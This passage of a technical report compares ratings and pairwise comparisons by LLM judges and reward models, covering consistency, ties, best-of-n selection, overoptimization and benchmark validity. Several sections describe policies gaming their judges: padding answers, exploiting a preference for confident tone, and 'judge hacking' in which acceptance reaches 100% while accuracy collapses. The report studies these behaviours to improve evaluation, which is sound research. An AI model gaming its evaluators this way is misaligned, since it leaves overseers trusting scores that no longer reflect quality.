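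Stable ratings aren't necessarily accurate, either. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six MT-Bench models by their Elo scores, which are calculated from wins and losses. They then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. These models climbed considerably in the ranking based on comparisons but much less in the one based on ratings. However, the bottom three by rating included GPT-4, generally regarded as the strongest of the six, so the ratings seem to have put the models in the wrong order even before the answers were changed.

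Ratings sometimes, but not always, beat comparisons when a judge has to resist a bias. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) argues that comparisons amplify judges' biases. In its tests, GPT-4o identified the better answer in 91% of one set of pairs by rating and 80% by comparison, but comparisons were one or two percentage points more accurate on three other sets. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that judges are easier to fool with adversarial answers, written to mislead them, when they rate than when they compare.

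### How often one judge contradicts itself

Three studies measured how well a judge's ratings agree with its own comparisons, each in a different way. In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues calculate a conflict ratio, the share of pairs on which the two formats give different verdicts:

$$\text{conflict ratio} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(S_{x,i} - S_{y,i}) \neq C_i\big]$$

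S is an answer's rating, and C is 1 if the judge prefers answer x in a direct comparison, −1 if it prefers y, and 0 for a tie. The bracket is 1 when the verdicts differ and 0 when they agree.

Smaller Llama judges contradicted themselves more often than the 70B model, with ratios of 30% for Llama-3.1-8B and 37% for Llama-3.2-3B. The ratio reached 59% for a version of the 8B model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics may have damaged that version's ability to judge.

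They also tested how much of the conflict came from whole-number ratings. They replaced the judge's printed rating with an average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probability for each. This cut the conflict ratio from 23% to 17% for Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 28% to 25.5% for GPT-4o, so rounding explains only some of the conflict.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 judges on 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, which is closer to best-of-n. Each judge rated every answer twice, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. Their consistency rate is the share of pairs in which the answer with the higher average also wins the comparison.

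| Judge | Consistency, easy set | Consistency, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 78% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 68% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 53% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46% | 38% |

GPT-5-Chat had the highest rate of the 13 judges on both sets. A rate below 50% doesn't necessarily mean a judge did worse than chance, because the comparison prompt allowed ties. On the easy set, 12 of the 13 judges were least consistent on safety questions. This may be because several answers refuse the same harmful request and earn the same rating, but the judge still picks a winner when comparing them.

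Much of the inconsistency between ratings and comparisons on the hard set would appear without any change of format, because the judges' comparisons are often inconsistent with each other. When Feng and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers, GPT-5-Chat changed its verdict on 44% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict on 25%.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this noise by repeating every judgment. For each of 29 tasks, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared the same two answers 50 times and rated each answer 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10. The flip rate, the share of comparisons that differed from the most common verdict for that pair, averaged 13.6%. It averaged 2.9% on 14 of the tasks and 23.6% on the other 15. The average ratings of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini.

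Yagubyan concludes that comparisons exaggerate weak or non-existent differences. But the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the ratings had little room to show a real difference. A judge that picks the same answer nearly every time may have found such a difference, or it may have a consistent bias, especially as GPT-4o-mini had written one of the two answers it was judging. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no independent verdict on which answer was better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* did have one, and it found that GPT-5's comparisons were right on 78.5% of the pairs that its ratings had tied.

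Contradictions matter less if the aim is to rank answers that differ widely in quality. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small judges compare school texts and student essays that people had already scored. A judge's consistency when the order was reversed predicted how well it reproduced the human ranking, but only for pairs far apart in quality. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on just 22% of school-text pairs, yet its ranking still correlated at 0.68 with the human one. This is less reassuring for an evaluator choosing between two versions of one policy, because their answers are likely to be close in quality.

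### Why a second answer changes the verdict

Psychologists have found similar reversals in people. In *The evaluability hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. Some saw only dictionary A, some only dictionary B, and others both.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | like new | torn cover |
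| Price offered when seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Price offered when seen together | $19 | $27 |

People valued Dictionary A at $4 more than the other when they saw only one dictionary and $8 less when they saw both, an interaction of $12. Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate in isolation. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. When people see both dictionaries, they can easily compare the number of entries, and this outweighs the cover. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein review many studies with such reversals and explain them the same way.

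For an LLM judge, a broken formatting instruction is like the torn cover, and completeness is like the number of entries. The orange-peeling example fits this pattern because broken rules dominated the separate ratings but not the comparisons. However, a second answer makes both relevant and irrelevant differences easier to see, so whether a comparison gives the better verdict depends on whether the difference it brings out matters. Comparing helped Hsee's students notice a relevant difference, that one dictionary had twice as many entries, but it may have helped Tripathi and colleagues' judges notice an irrelevant one, that one answer sounded more confident.

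Hsee's students gave a price in every condition, so only the presence of the other dictionary changed. Switching from ratings to comparisons also changes the response, from a score to a choice. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, first published in 1988, showed that the type of response can matter even when people have the same information. People give more weight to the attribute they consider most important when they choose between two options than when they adjust one option until it is as good as the other. They also describe a compatibility principle, by which an attribute counts for more when it matches the form of the response, as an amount of money does when people name a price.

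An evaluator can separate these two causes by showing raters both answers side by side and having them rate each one, as Bansal and colleagues did. Raters then see the second answer but still give the same kind of response.

Extra material of modest value is a third case in which the formats can diverge. In *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, Weaver and Garcia found across four studies that people average the items in a package when they judge it alone and add them up when they judge it beside another. A minor job on an impressive CV therefore lowers the average but raises the total. Somewhat similarly, the speech judges in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* preferred speech with richer content in 57% to 85% of comparisons but did not consistently rate it higher. If judges of written answers do the same, a policy trained on comparisons could gain by adding marginally useful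 paragraphs that would leave ratings unchanged or even lower them.

None of this shows that language models judge as people do, but there is some direct evidence that an LLM judge's criteria shift with the answers it is comparing. When Feng and colleagues had judges write one set of criteria per question and use it for every pair of answers, verdicts changed with the order of the answers 16% less often.

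### Choosing a second format

For a policy trained on comparisons, ratings against a specific criterion are a useful second format, because a change in style alone is less likely to raise them. A finer scale, or an average of several ratings, is less likely to produce ties that hide a real improvement. For a policy trained on ratings, comparisons can show improvements among answers that already score near the maximum. The evaluator should then check whether the winning answers are also longer or more assertive.

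| Format | Tends to over-reward | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Answers with no obvious fault, even if they are thin; text written to mislead the judge | Small differences between good answers; missing detail that a fuller answer would reveal |
| Comparison | Confident tone, length and flattery; extra material of little value; a favoured position, if the judge sees only one order | Ties between equally good answers; a minor broken instruction in an assertive answer; the fact that both answers are poor |

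## How much a gain should shrink in another format

When a gain of 11 points measured by comparison becomes 4 measured by rating, part of the drop may be harmless. Ties shrink win rates, and selecting answers by one score usually raises that score more than a related one. An evaluator can estimate both effects and see how much of the drop they don't explain. The calculations for both are this report's own and don't come from a published study, though the selection calculation uses a standard property of normal distributions.

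### Ties

Let t be the share of prompts that end in a tie, and p the share of the remaining prompts that the policy wins. With ties as half a win, the win rate is:

$$w = \frac{t}{2} + (1-t)\,p \qquad\text{so}\qquad w - \frac{1}{2} = (1-t)\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Ties multiply the distance from 50% by 1 − t. If the tie rate stays the same during training, they also multiply the gain by 1 − t. Switching from comparisons to ratings should therefore multiply a gain by (1 − t_ratings) / (1 − t_comparisons), if p is the same in both formats.

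In the study by Bansal and colleagues, people's comparisons produced ties in 30.9% of pairs and their ratings in 40.8%. The multiplier is the ratio of the shares without ties, 0.592/0.691 = 0.86. Applying it to the comparison-trained policy's gain of 11.2 points gives 9.6. The observed gain by rating was 4.3, so ties explain only 1.6 points of the 6.9-point drop. For the rating-trained policy, applying the same multiplier to 5.3 points gives 4.5, and the observed gain was 5.0.

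These tie rates come from pairs of Alpaca answers, but the win rates come from a test against DaVinci-003, where tie rates may differ. Even so, no single multiplier fits both policies. To shrink 11.2 points to 4.3, people rating the answers would have had to give ties on about 73% of prompts, and the rating-trained policy would then have gained only 2.0 points. Sampling error is a more serious objection. If the win rates were independent, the gap between the predicted 9.6 points and the observed 4.3 would be only about 1.3 standard errors.

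The formula also assumes that ties fall on prompts at random. If judges tie the closest pairs instead, a gain shrinks less, because the remaining prompts have clearer differences. Suppose the quality difference between two answers is normally distributed across prompts, and the judge declares a tie when it is smaller than c standard deviations. Near a win rate of 50%, the gain is then multiplied by about e^(−c²/2) instead of 1 − t. The human tie rates correspond to c = 0.40 for comparisons and 0.54 for ratings, which gives a predicted gain of 10.5 points instead of 9.6.

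The choice of assumption matters more when the tie rates are far apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 tied 59.8% of 7,000 pairs when it rated answers from 0 to 100, but only 3.9% when it compared them. At those rates, a 10-point gain measured by comparison would shrink to 4.2 points measured by rating if ties were random, and to 7.0 if they fell on the closest pairs. GPT-5's comparisons were nearly as accurate on the pairs it had tied by rating as on all pairs. Many of the tied pairs were therefore not especially close, which favours the lower prediction.

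Training can also change the tie rate. A policy that wins 30% of decided prompts has a win rate of 34% with 20% ties and 38% with 40% ties, a four-point gain without winning a larger share of decided prompts. An evaluator who records t and p separately, before and after training, can detect this.

### Selecting by one score and evaluating by another

Suppose that scores in formats A and B are jointly normal among answers to the same prompt, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is r. An answer that scores 2 in format A then scores 2r on average in format B. If best-of-n selects answers by their A scores, the expected gains are:

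$$\text{gain in A} = m_n \qquad\qquad \text{gain in B} = r\,m_n$$

Here m_n is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for n = 4 and 2.34 for n = 64. With r = 0.5, best-of-64 raises the A score by 2.34 standard deviations and the B score by 1.17. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) prove the equivalent result for a reward model and the true reward, assuming both are linear functions of normally distributed features.

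In practice, a reward model selects the answers and people or an LLM judge evaluate them. Let r_A be the within-prompt correlation between the reward model's scores and the evaluator's scores in the training format, and r_B the same correlation for the other format. The matched gain is r_A m_n, the mismatched gain is r_B m_n, and their ratio is:

$$\frac{\text{matched gain}}{\text{mismatched gain}} = \frac{r_A}{r_B}$$

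The number of answers cancels out. Drawing more of them increases both gains but leaves their ratio unchanged.

Two policies can also switch ranks even though both have improved. The example below uses invented correlations and n = 64. Win rates are against a random answer from the starting model, with no ties.

| Policy | Correlation with comparison scores | Correlation with rating scores | Win rate by comparison | Win rate by rating |
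|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, comparison-trained | 0.5 | 0.3 | 81% | 69% |
| Q, rating-trained | 0.4 | 0.4 | 75% | 75% |

P leads by 6 points in one format and trails by 6 in the other, but both policies score well above the 50% that the starting model would score against itself. The fact that the ranking changes between formats is therefore not evidence that either policy has exploited its reward model.

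The selection model predicts the performance of real judges reasonably well. It predicts that a judge with a within-prompt correlation of 0.4 will achieve 40% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over random choice. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports the correlation and the percentage achieved for five judges choosing the best of four answers. The correlations range from 0.23 to 0.70, and each prediction is within six percentage points of the result. However, best-of-4 is an easy test because it rarely selects an extreme answer.

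Real scores are not exactly normal, either. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) had a large reward model score 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, and plotted the scores for four of the prompts. All four distributions had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. With fewer exceptionally good answers than in a normal distribution, the gain from a large n is probably somewhat smaller than m_n implies.

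### Real disagreement and noise

To predict a drop, an evaluator needs r_B/r_A, which published studies rarely report. The rate at which the two formats agree gives a rough estimate. If scores in the two formats are jointly normal with correlation r, they put two answers in the same order with this probability:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

In the human judgments that Bansal and colleagues collected, ratings and comparisons agreed on 66% of the pairs for which both gave a choice, so r is about 0.48. This estimate is probably a little high because it leaves out tied pairs. If the reward model's scores are related to human ratings only through what ratings have in common with comparisons, r_B/r_A is also 0.48, and the 9.6 points that remain after the tie correction shrink to 4.6, close to the observed 4.3.

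But this calculation treats all disagreement as a real difference between the formats, and much of it may be the ordinary noise that also appears when people all use the same format. If it were all noise, r_B/r_A would be 1. The noise would lower both correlations equally, because the people who judged the final answers had not supplied the training feedback in either format. Ties would then be the only reason for a drop, and the prediction would stay at 9.6.

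The predicted gain by rating is therefore between 4.6 and 9.6 points, depending on how much of the disagreement is real. The rating-trained policy gained 5.0 points by rating, so the same calculation gives a predicted gain of between 2.8 and 5.8 points by comparison.

| Policy | Gain in the training format | Predicted gain in the other format | Observed gain in the other format |
|---|---|---|---|
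| Comparison-trained | 11.2 | 4.6 to 9.6 | 4.3 |
| Rating-trained | 5.0 | 2.8 to 5.8 | 5.3 |

The comparison-trained policy's gain is just below the bottom of its range, close to where it would be if nearly all the disagreement were real. The rating-trained policy's gain is near the top of its range, which would fit if nearly all the disagreement were noise. The standard error on each gain is about 3 points, too large to tell which explanation is right. Still, ties and ordinary selection could produce a drop as large as the one from 11.2 to 4.3 without any exploitation of the reward model.

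An evaluator can narrow the range by collecting a second, independent set of judgments in the training format. Dividing the correlation between the two formats by the correlation between the two sets of training-format judgments gives an estimate of r_B/r_A with the shared noise removed.

### Why a gain can become a loss

In the selection model, the gain in format B is negative only if r_B is negative, meaning that the reward model tends to give higher scores to those of the starting model's answers that raters like less. But a correlation that is positive for the starting model's answers may not hold for the answers a trained policy writes. Suppose the starting model's longer answers are usually more complete, so they do better in both formats. The reward model learns to favour length, and the policy learns to write longer answers. Once the answers contain everything useful, further length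 is padding, which may still win comparisons but lower ratings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this kind of failure with GPT-3 models. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the large model's scores for the results. These scores are the reference reward, shifted so that the starting model averages zero.

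They plotted the reference reward against d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the starting model. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n, it follows from n alone:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n} \qquad\qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

| n | m_n | KL | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
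| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 2.43 |

Two formulas fitted the reference reward R well, one for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant α controls the rise and β controls the later fall. Both depend on the method and the reward model. R peaks where its slope is zero, and the whole gain is lost at the distance where R returns to zero.

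| Method | Distance at the peak | Reference reward at the peak | Distance at which the gain is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(α/β − 1) | βe^(α/β − 1) | e^(α/β) |

Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the distance from the starting model at which the gain peaks, and reinforcement learning loses it at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Beyond those points, the policy is worse than the starting model.

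The selection model accounts for the first part of the best-of-n curve. In the table of distances, m_n is always about 1.3 times d, so a gain of r m_n grows almost linearly with d, with a slope of 1.3r. The term αd represents this linear growth, and −βd² is the departure from it. Gao and colleagues offer a similar explanation based on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They attribute the shortfall in α to noise in the reward model and most of β to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. They also show that independent, normally distributed noise could never make the reference reward fall as the reward model's score rises.

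One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the small reward model and 0.48 with the large one. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which raised the small model's score to 0.90 but lowered the large model's to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the large model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

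Under best-of-n, the reference reward can peak early but take far more samples to fall back to zero. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at d = 2, or about 150 answers per prompt, and reaches zero at d = 4, or about 24 million. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this practical limit on sampling, since each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. If these curves carry over to a second format, an evaluator should expect a gain from best-of-64 to shrink, and should consider a sign reversal a more serious possibility after long reinforcement learning.

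However, a poor reward model can greatly reduce accuracy at a moderate n. Yu and colleagues used best-of-n to choose among answers from Llama-3.2-3B and measured the accuracy of the chosen answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a set of harder reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

None of these experiments changed only the response form. Gao and colleagues replaced one reward model with another, and Yu and colleagues replaced a reward model with a check for the right answer. Their curves show that a gain in one score can come with a loss in another. They don't show whether ratings and comparisons from the same judge diverge as far. Testing that would require the same measurements in both formats.

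### What later studies confirmed

The values of α and β were fitted to 2022 models, which are now old, but the general pattern has held up better. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reference model, Qwen3 reward models and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They found that the peak gain rises with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, so each tenfold increase in data adds less than the one before. They also recommend letting the KL divergence grow only as fast as log M, because a policy that moves further than its data can support risks losing part of its gain.

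Policies trained with direct alignment methods such as DPO can also get worse with too much optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the starting model, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted them well. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the data confirm the rise and fall but not the exact shape of the curve. Many runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the training data. The largest model trained with IPO, one of the related methods, showed little or no decline.

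That study used comparisons for both training feedback and evaluation, so a policy can get worse even in its own training format when a different judge evaluates it.

Penalizing distance from the starting model has not been a dependable remedy. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the reference reward as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with an LLM judge that gives its verdict without reasoning, and the trained policies exploited the judge at every weight.

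With some LLM judges, accuracy falls without rising first. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, rewarding them according to the verdicts of LLM judges that could not see the correct answers. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, and under the weaker judges it fell. In the worst case, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy dropped from 33% to 2%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the training method could improve that policy.

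Wang says this differs from the pattern Gao and colleagues found, because the policies exploited errors the judges made from the beginning. Yet all the judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance before training. A positive correlation at the start therefore doesn't guarantee even a temporary gain from reinforcement learning.

### Varying the amount of optimization

With best-of-n, an evaluator can distinguish ordinary selection from overoptimization by measuring the gain in both formats at several values of n. If selection is the only cause of the drop, both gains grow in proportion to m_n, so their ratio stays roughly constant. If the gain in the second format levels off or falls while the gain in the first keeps rising, the reward model has begun to select answers on which the two formats disagree more.

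This takes only one set of answers. The evaluator draws 64 per prompt, has each one judged against the opponent's answer in both formats, and estimates the gain at n = 16 by averaging over the possible subsets of 16. Gao and colleagues used this kind of estimator. For a policy trained with reinforcement learning or DPO, checkpoints from different stages of training can replace the different values of n. They need to include early ones, since the best checkpoint may come well before the end.

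## Choosing a reward model from a benchmark in a different format

Before training, a developer has to pick a reward model or LLM judge, usually by its score on a public benchmark. The benchmark can use a different format from the developer's, and a high score in one format doesn't guarantee good results in the other.

### Two answers, four answers or the policy's own

With two fixed answers per prompt, as in the original RewardBench, guessing scores 50%. Best-of-n is harder because the best answer has to outscore every other candidate. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that scores reward models both ways, points out that a single ranking error fails the whole prompt. Suppose a reward model scores the best answer above any one rival 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will score that answer above all of three rivals about 51% of the time (0.8³).

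Reinforcement learning differs even more from a benchmark of fixed pairs, because the reward model scores answers that the policy writes, and these change during training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of ready-made answer pairs and pairs sampled from the starting policy. The model trained only on ready-made pairs ranked 76% of ready-made pairs correctly, but only 59% of the policy's pairs. The model trained only on the policy's pairs ranked 63% of ready-made pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs correctly. The first model would therefore score higher on a benchmark of ready-made answers, even though the second is better at ranking the answers it would score in training.

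### Agreement across prompts and within them

A judge can also agree fairly well with reference scores overall and still choose badly among answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Eddie Landesberg had GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Three answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one of them with different instructions, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with stored reference scores across all the answers, but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

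The overall correlation is higher because some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. Differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's ratings and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Recognising these differences raises the overall correlation but doesn't help a judge choose between answers to one prompt.

Landesberg measures the quality of the choice by recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

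$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

Each Q is the average reference score of the answers picked by the judge, by random choice, or by a perfect judge. Suppose four answers have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages 0.74. If the judge gives all four the same rating, the choice is random and recovery is zero. If the judge always picks the second-best answer, it does worse than chance on this prompt, and recovery is −27%.

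GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, and it picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs.

Easy cases can hide this weakness. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the original four answers.

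A small pilot drew all four answers from one model, which is closer to ordinary best-of-n. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings correlated with the reference at 0.70 overall and 0.29 within prompts, but its recovery was only 2.2%. The recovery figure is very uncertain because the pilot used 24 prompts.

### When comparisons measure quality better

In Landesberg's test of 7,000 pairs, GPT-5's comparisons had far fewer ties than its ratings and were also more accurate.

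| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, excluding ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with the reference, ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery, best of two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from fewer ties. If the ratings had tied only 3.9% of pairs and stayed 75.2% accurate on the rest, their agreement would have been about 74%, counting each tie as half.

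A larger gain when answers are compared may therefore reflect better measurement rather than inflation. If training improves a policy's answers by too little to change most of their ratings, the evaluator will see the same kind of drop as Bansal and colleagues did. The drop alone can't show which format is more accurate. Landesberg could compare the formats' accuracy only because each answer had a separate reference score.

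More sensitive comparisons should increase the measured gains of every policy that has really improved, however it was trained. Bansal and colleagues saw this in their fine-tuning check, but not clearly in their main human evaluation.

Comparisons were more accurate in this test, but that may not hold after training. Landesberg used answers from existing models and trained no policies. If a policy learns to exploit a judge's preference for confident or longer answers, that judge's comparisons could become less accurate.

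The test has other limits. The two prompts differed in more than the response form, the reference scores are only a proxy for quality, and 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which raises recovery. The best-of-four results also conflict. On 3,741 prompts, combining the available comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of these prompts had comparisons for all six pairs. When Landesberg collected all six in a separate test, ratings did better than comparisons.

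| Judge | Prompts | Recovery by rating | Recovery by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5's 79.8% is far above its 21.0% on the main benchmark, so these 40 prompts are probably not typical. An advantage in choosing between two answers may not carry over to choosing among four.

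Ties are common with other judges and tasks too. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges of code, about half of the verdicts based on 1–5 ratings were ties. DeepCoder-14B picked the right answer in 27% of cases and the wrong one in 17%, and gave both the same rating in the other 56%.

Breaking ties doesn't necessarily make a judge much more accurate. On 500 prompts, Landesberg averaged five ratings per answer instead of using one. The share of prompts with a tie for the highest rating fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

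### From benchmark score to trained policy

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark closer to best-of-n. Most of its 1,865 prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. Leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. A subset called Ties has prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right answers similar scores.

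Malik and colleagues tested LLM judges in two ways, asking them to pick the best of four answers and to rate each answer alone, then reported the higher of the two results. A judge's published score may therefore come from a different format than the one a developer plans to use.

The benchmark predicts best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select the best of 16 answers per prompt, all written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their average results on seven test sets covering mathematics, code, factual questions and instruction following. Most of these tasks have answers that can be checked, so the correlation is weaker evidence about tasks where quality is a matter of judgment.

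The benchmark predicts the results of reinforcement learning less well. The researchers used PPO to train the same policy with 17 of the reward models. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. These results are for each run's best checkpoint, which could hide differences in how soon the policies began to get worse.

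Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores gave poor results because they had a different origin from the policy. Performance dropped when the reward model was built on a Llama Instruct model instead of a Tulu one, or when its training prompts differed from those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model related to the policy, instead of using the published reward model as is.

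A benchmark can predict training results better if its subject matches the intended use. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, trained a Tulu policy by GRPO with 17 reward models and tested it on questions about different cultures. Scores on their own four-answer cultural benchmark explained more than 60% of the variance in the results, compared with less than 10% for M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench. The two benchmarks differ in both subject and number of answers, so the result doesn't show how much of this difference is due to format.

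Reward models that do equally well at best-of-n can produce different results in training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three types of reward model performed similarly when selecting from several answers, but policies trained by PPO with two of them quickly got worse. *R-Align* (2026) trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each of two LLM judges that had comparable benchmark scores. The training reward rose in both cases, but the policy's performance kept improving with one judge and collapsed with the other.

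A more accurate judge can train a worse policy even if the response form never changes. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used comparisons throughout to train and evaluate models that write stories. Some of their judges reasoned before giving a verdict, while others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on fixed pairs of stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the same reference judge. More training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

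*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found the opposite, that reasoning judges trained better policies. In the story-writing study, the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, and the reference judge was itself a verdict-only model from the same family. When Raychev and colleagues had another judge compare the best policies' stories, it preferred those from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the advantage.

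### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Reinforcement learning depends on both the order of the scores and the size of the differences between them. Suppose a policy writes three answers to a prompt with equal probability, and two reward models, M and N, score them.

| Answer | True quality | Score from M | Score from N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.49 | 0.1 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
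| Good | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |

M ranks all three pairs correctly. N ranks the poor answer above the fair one, so it gets one of the three wrong. In a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each answer, a small training step changes the parameter for answer y in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where π(y) is the probability of the answer, r(y) is its score and r̄ is the policy's average score. For the good answer, this is 0.003 with M and 0.21 with N. Combining the effects on all three answers, the policy's average true quality at first rises 45 times as fast with N as with M.

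Multiplying M's scores by a constant would fix this example. It would not help if M already used the full range from 0 to 1 but gave the extreme scores only to answers the policy almost never writes. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would widen the small differences but would amplify any noise in the scores equally.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. However accurate a reward model is, training can be arbitrarily slow if the scores it gives the policy's likely answers vary too little. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there.

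They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, using a large reward model as the reference. To make a perfectly accurate model with low variance, they moved the reference model's scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the reward models on a common scale, then trained a policy with each. Training with the perfectly accurate, low-variance model raised the reference reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models.

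Across the seven reward functions in this experiment, including the reference itself, the gain after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because one of the seven was deliberately made to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. With longer training, the less accurate models' gains levelled off sooner and could reverse.

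The variance also depends on which policy writes the answers. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models and found that the best reward model depended on the starting policy, so a single benchmark ranking can't identify the best one for every policy.

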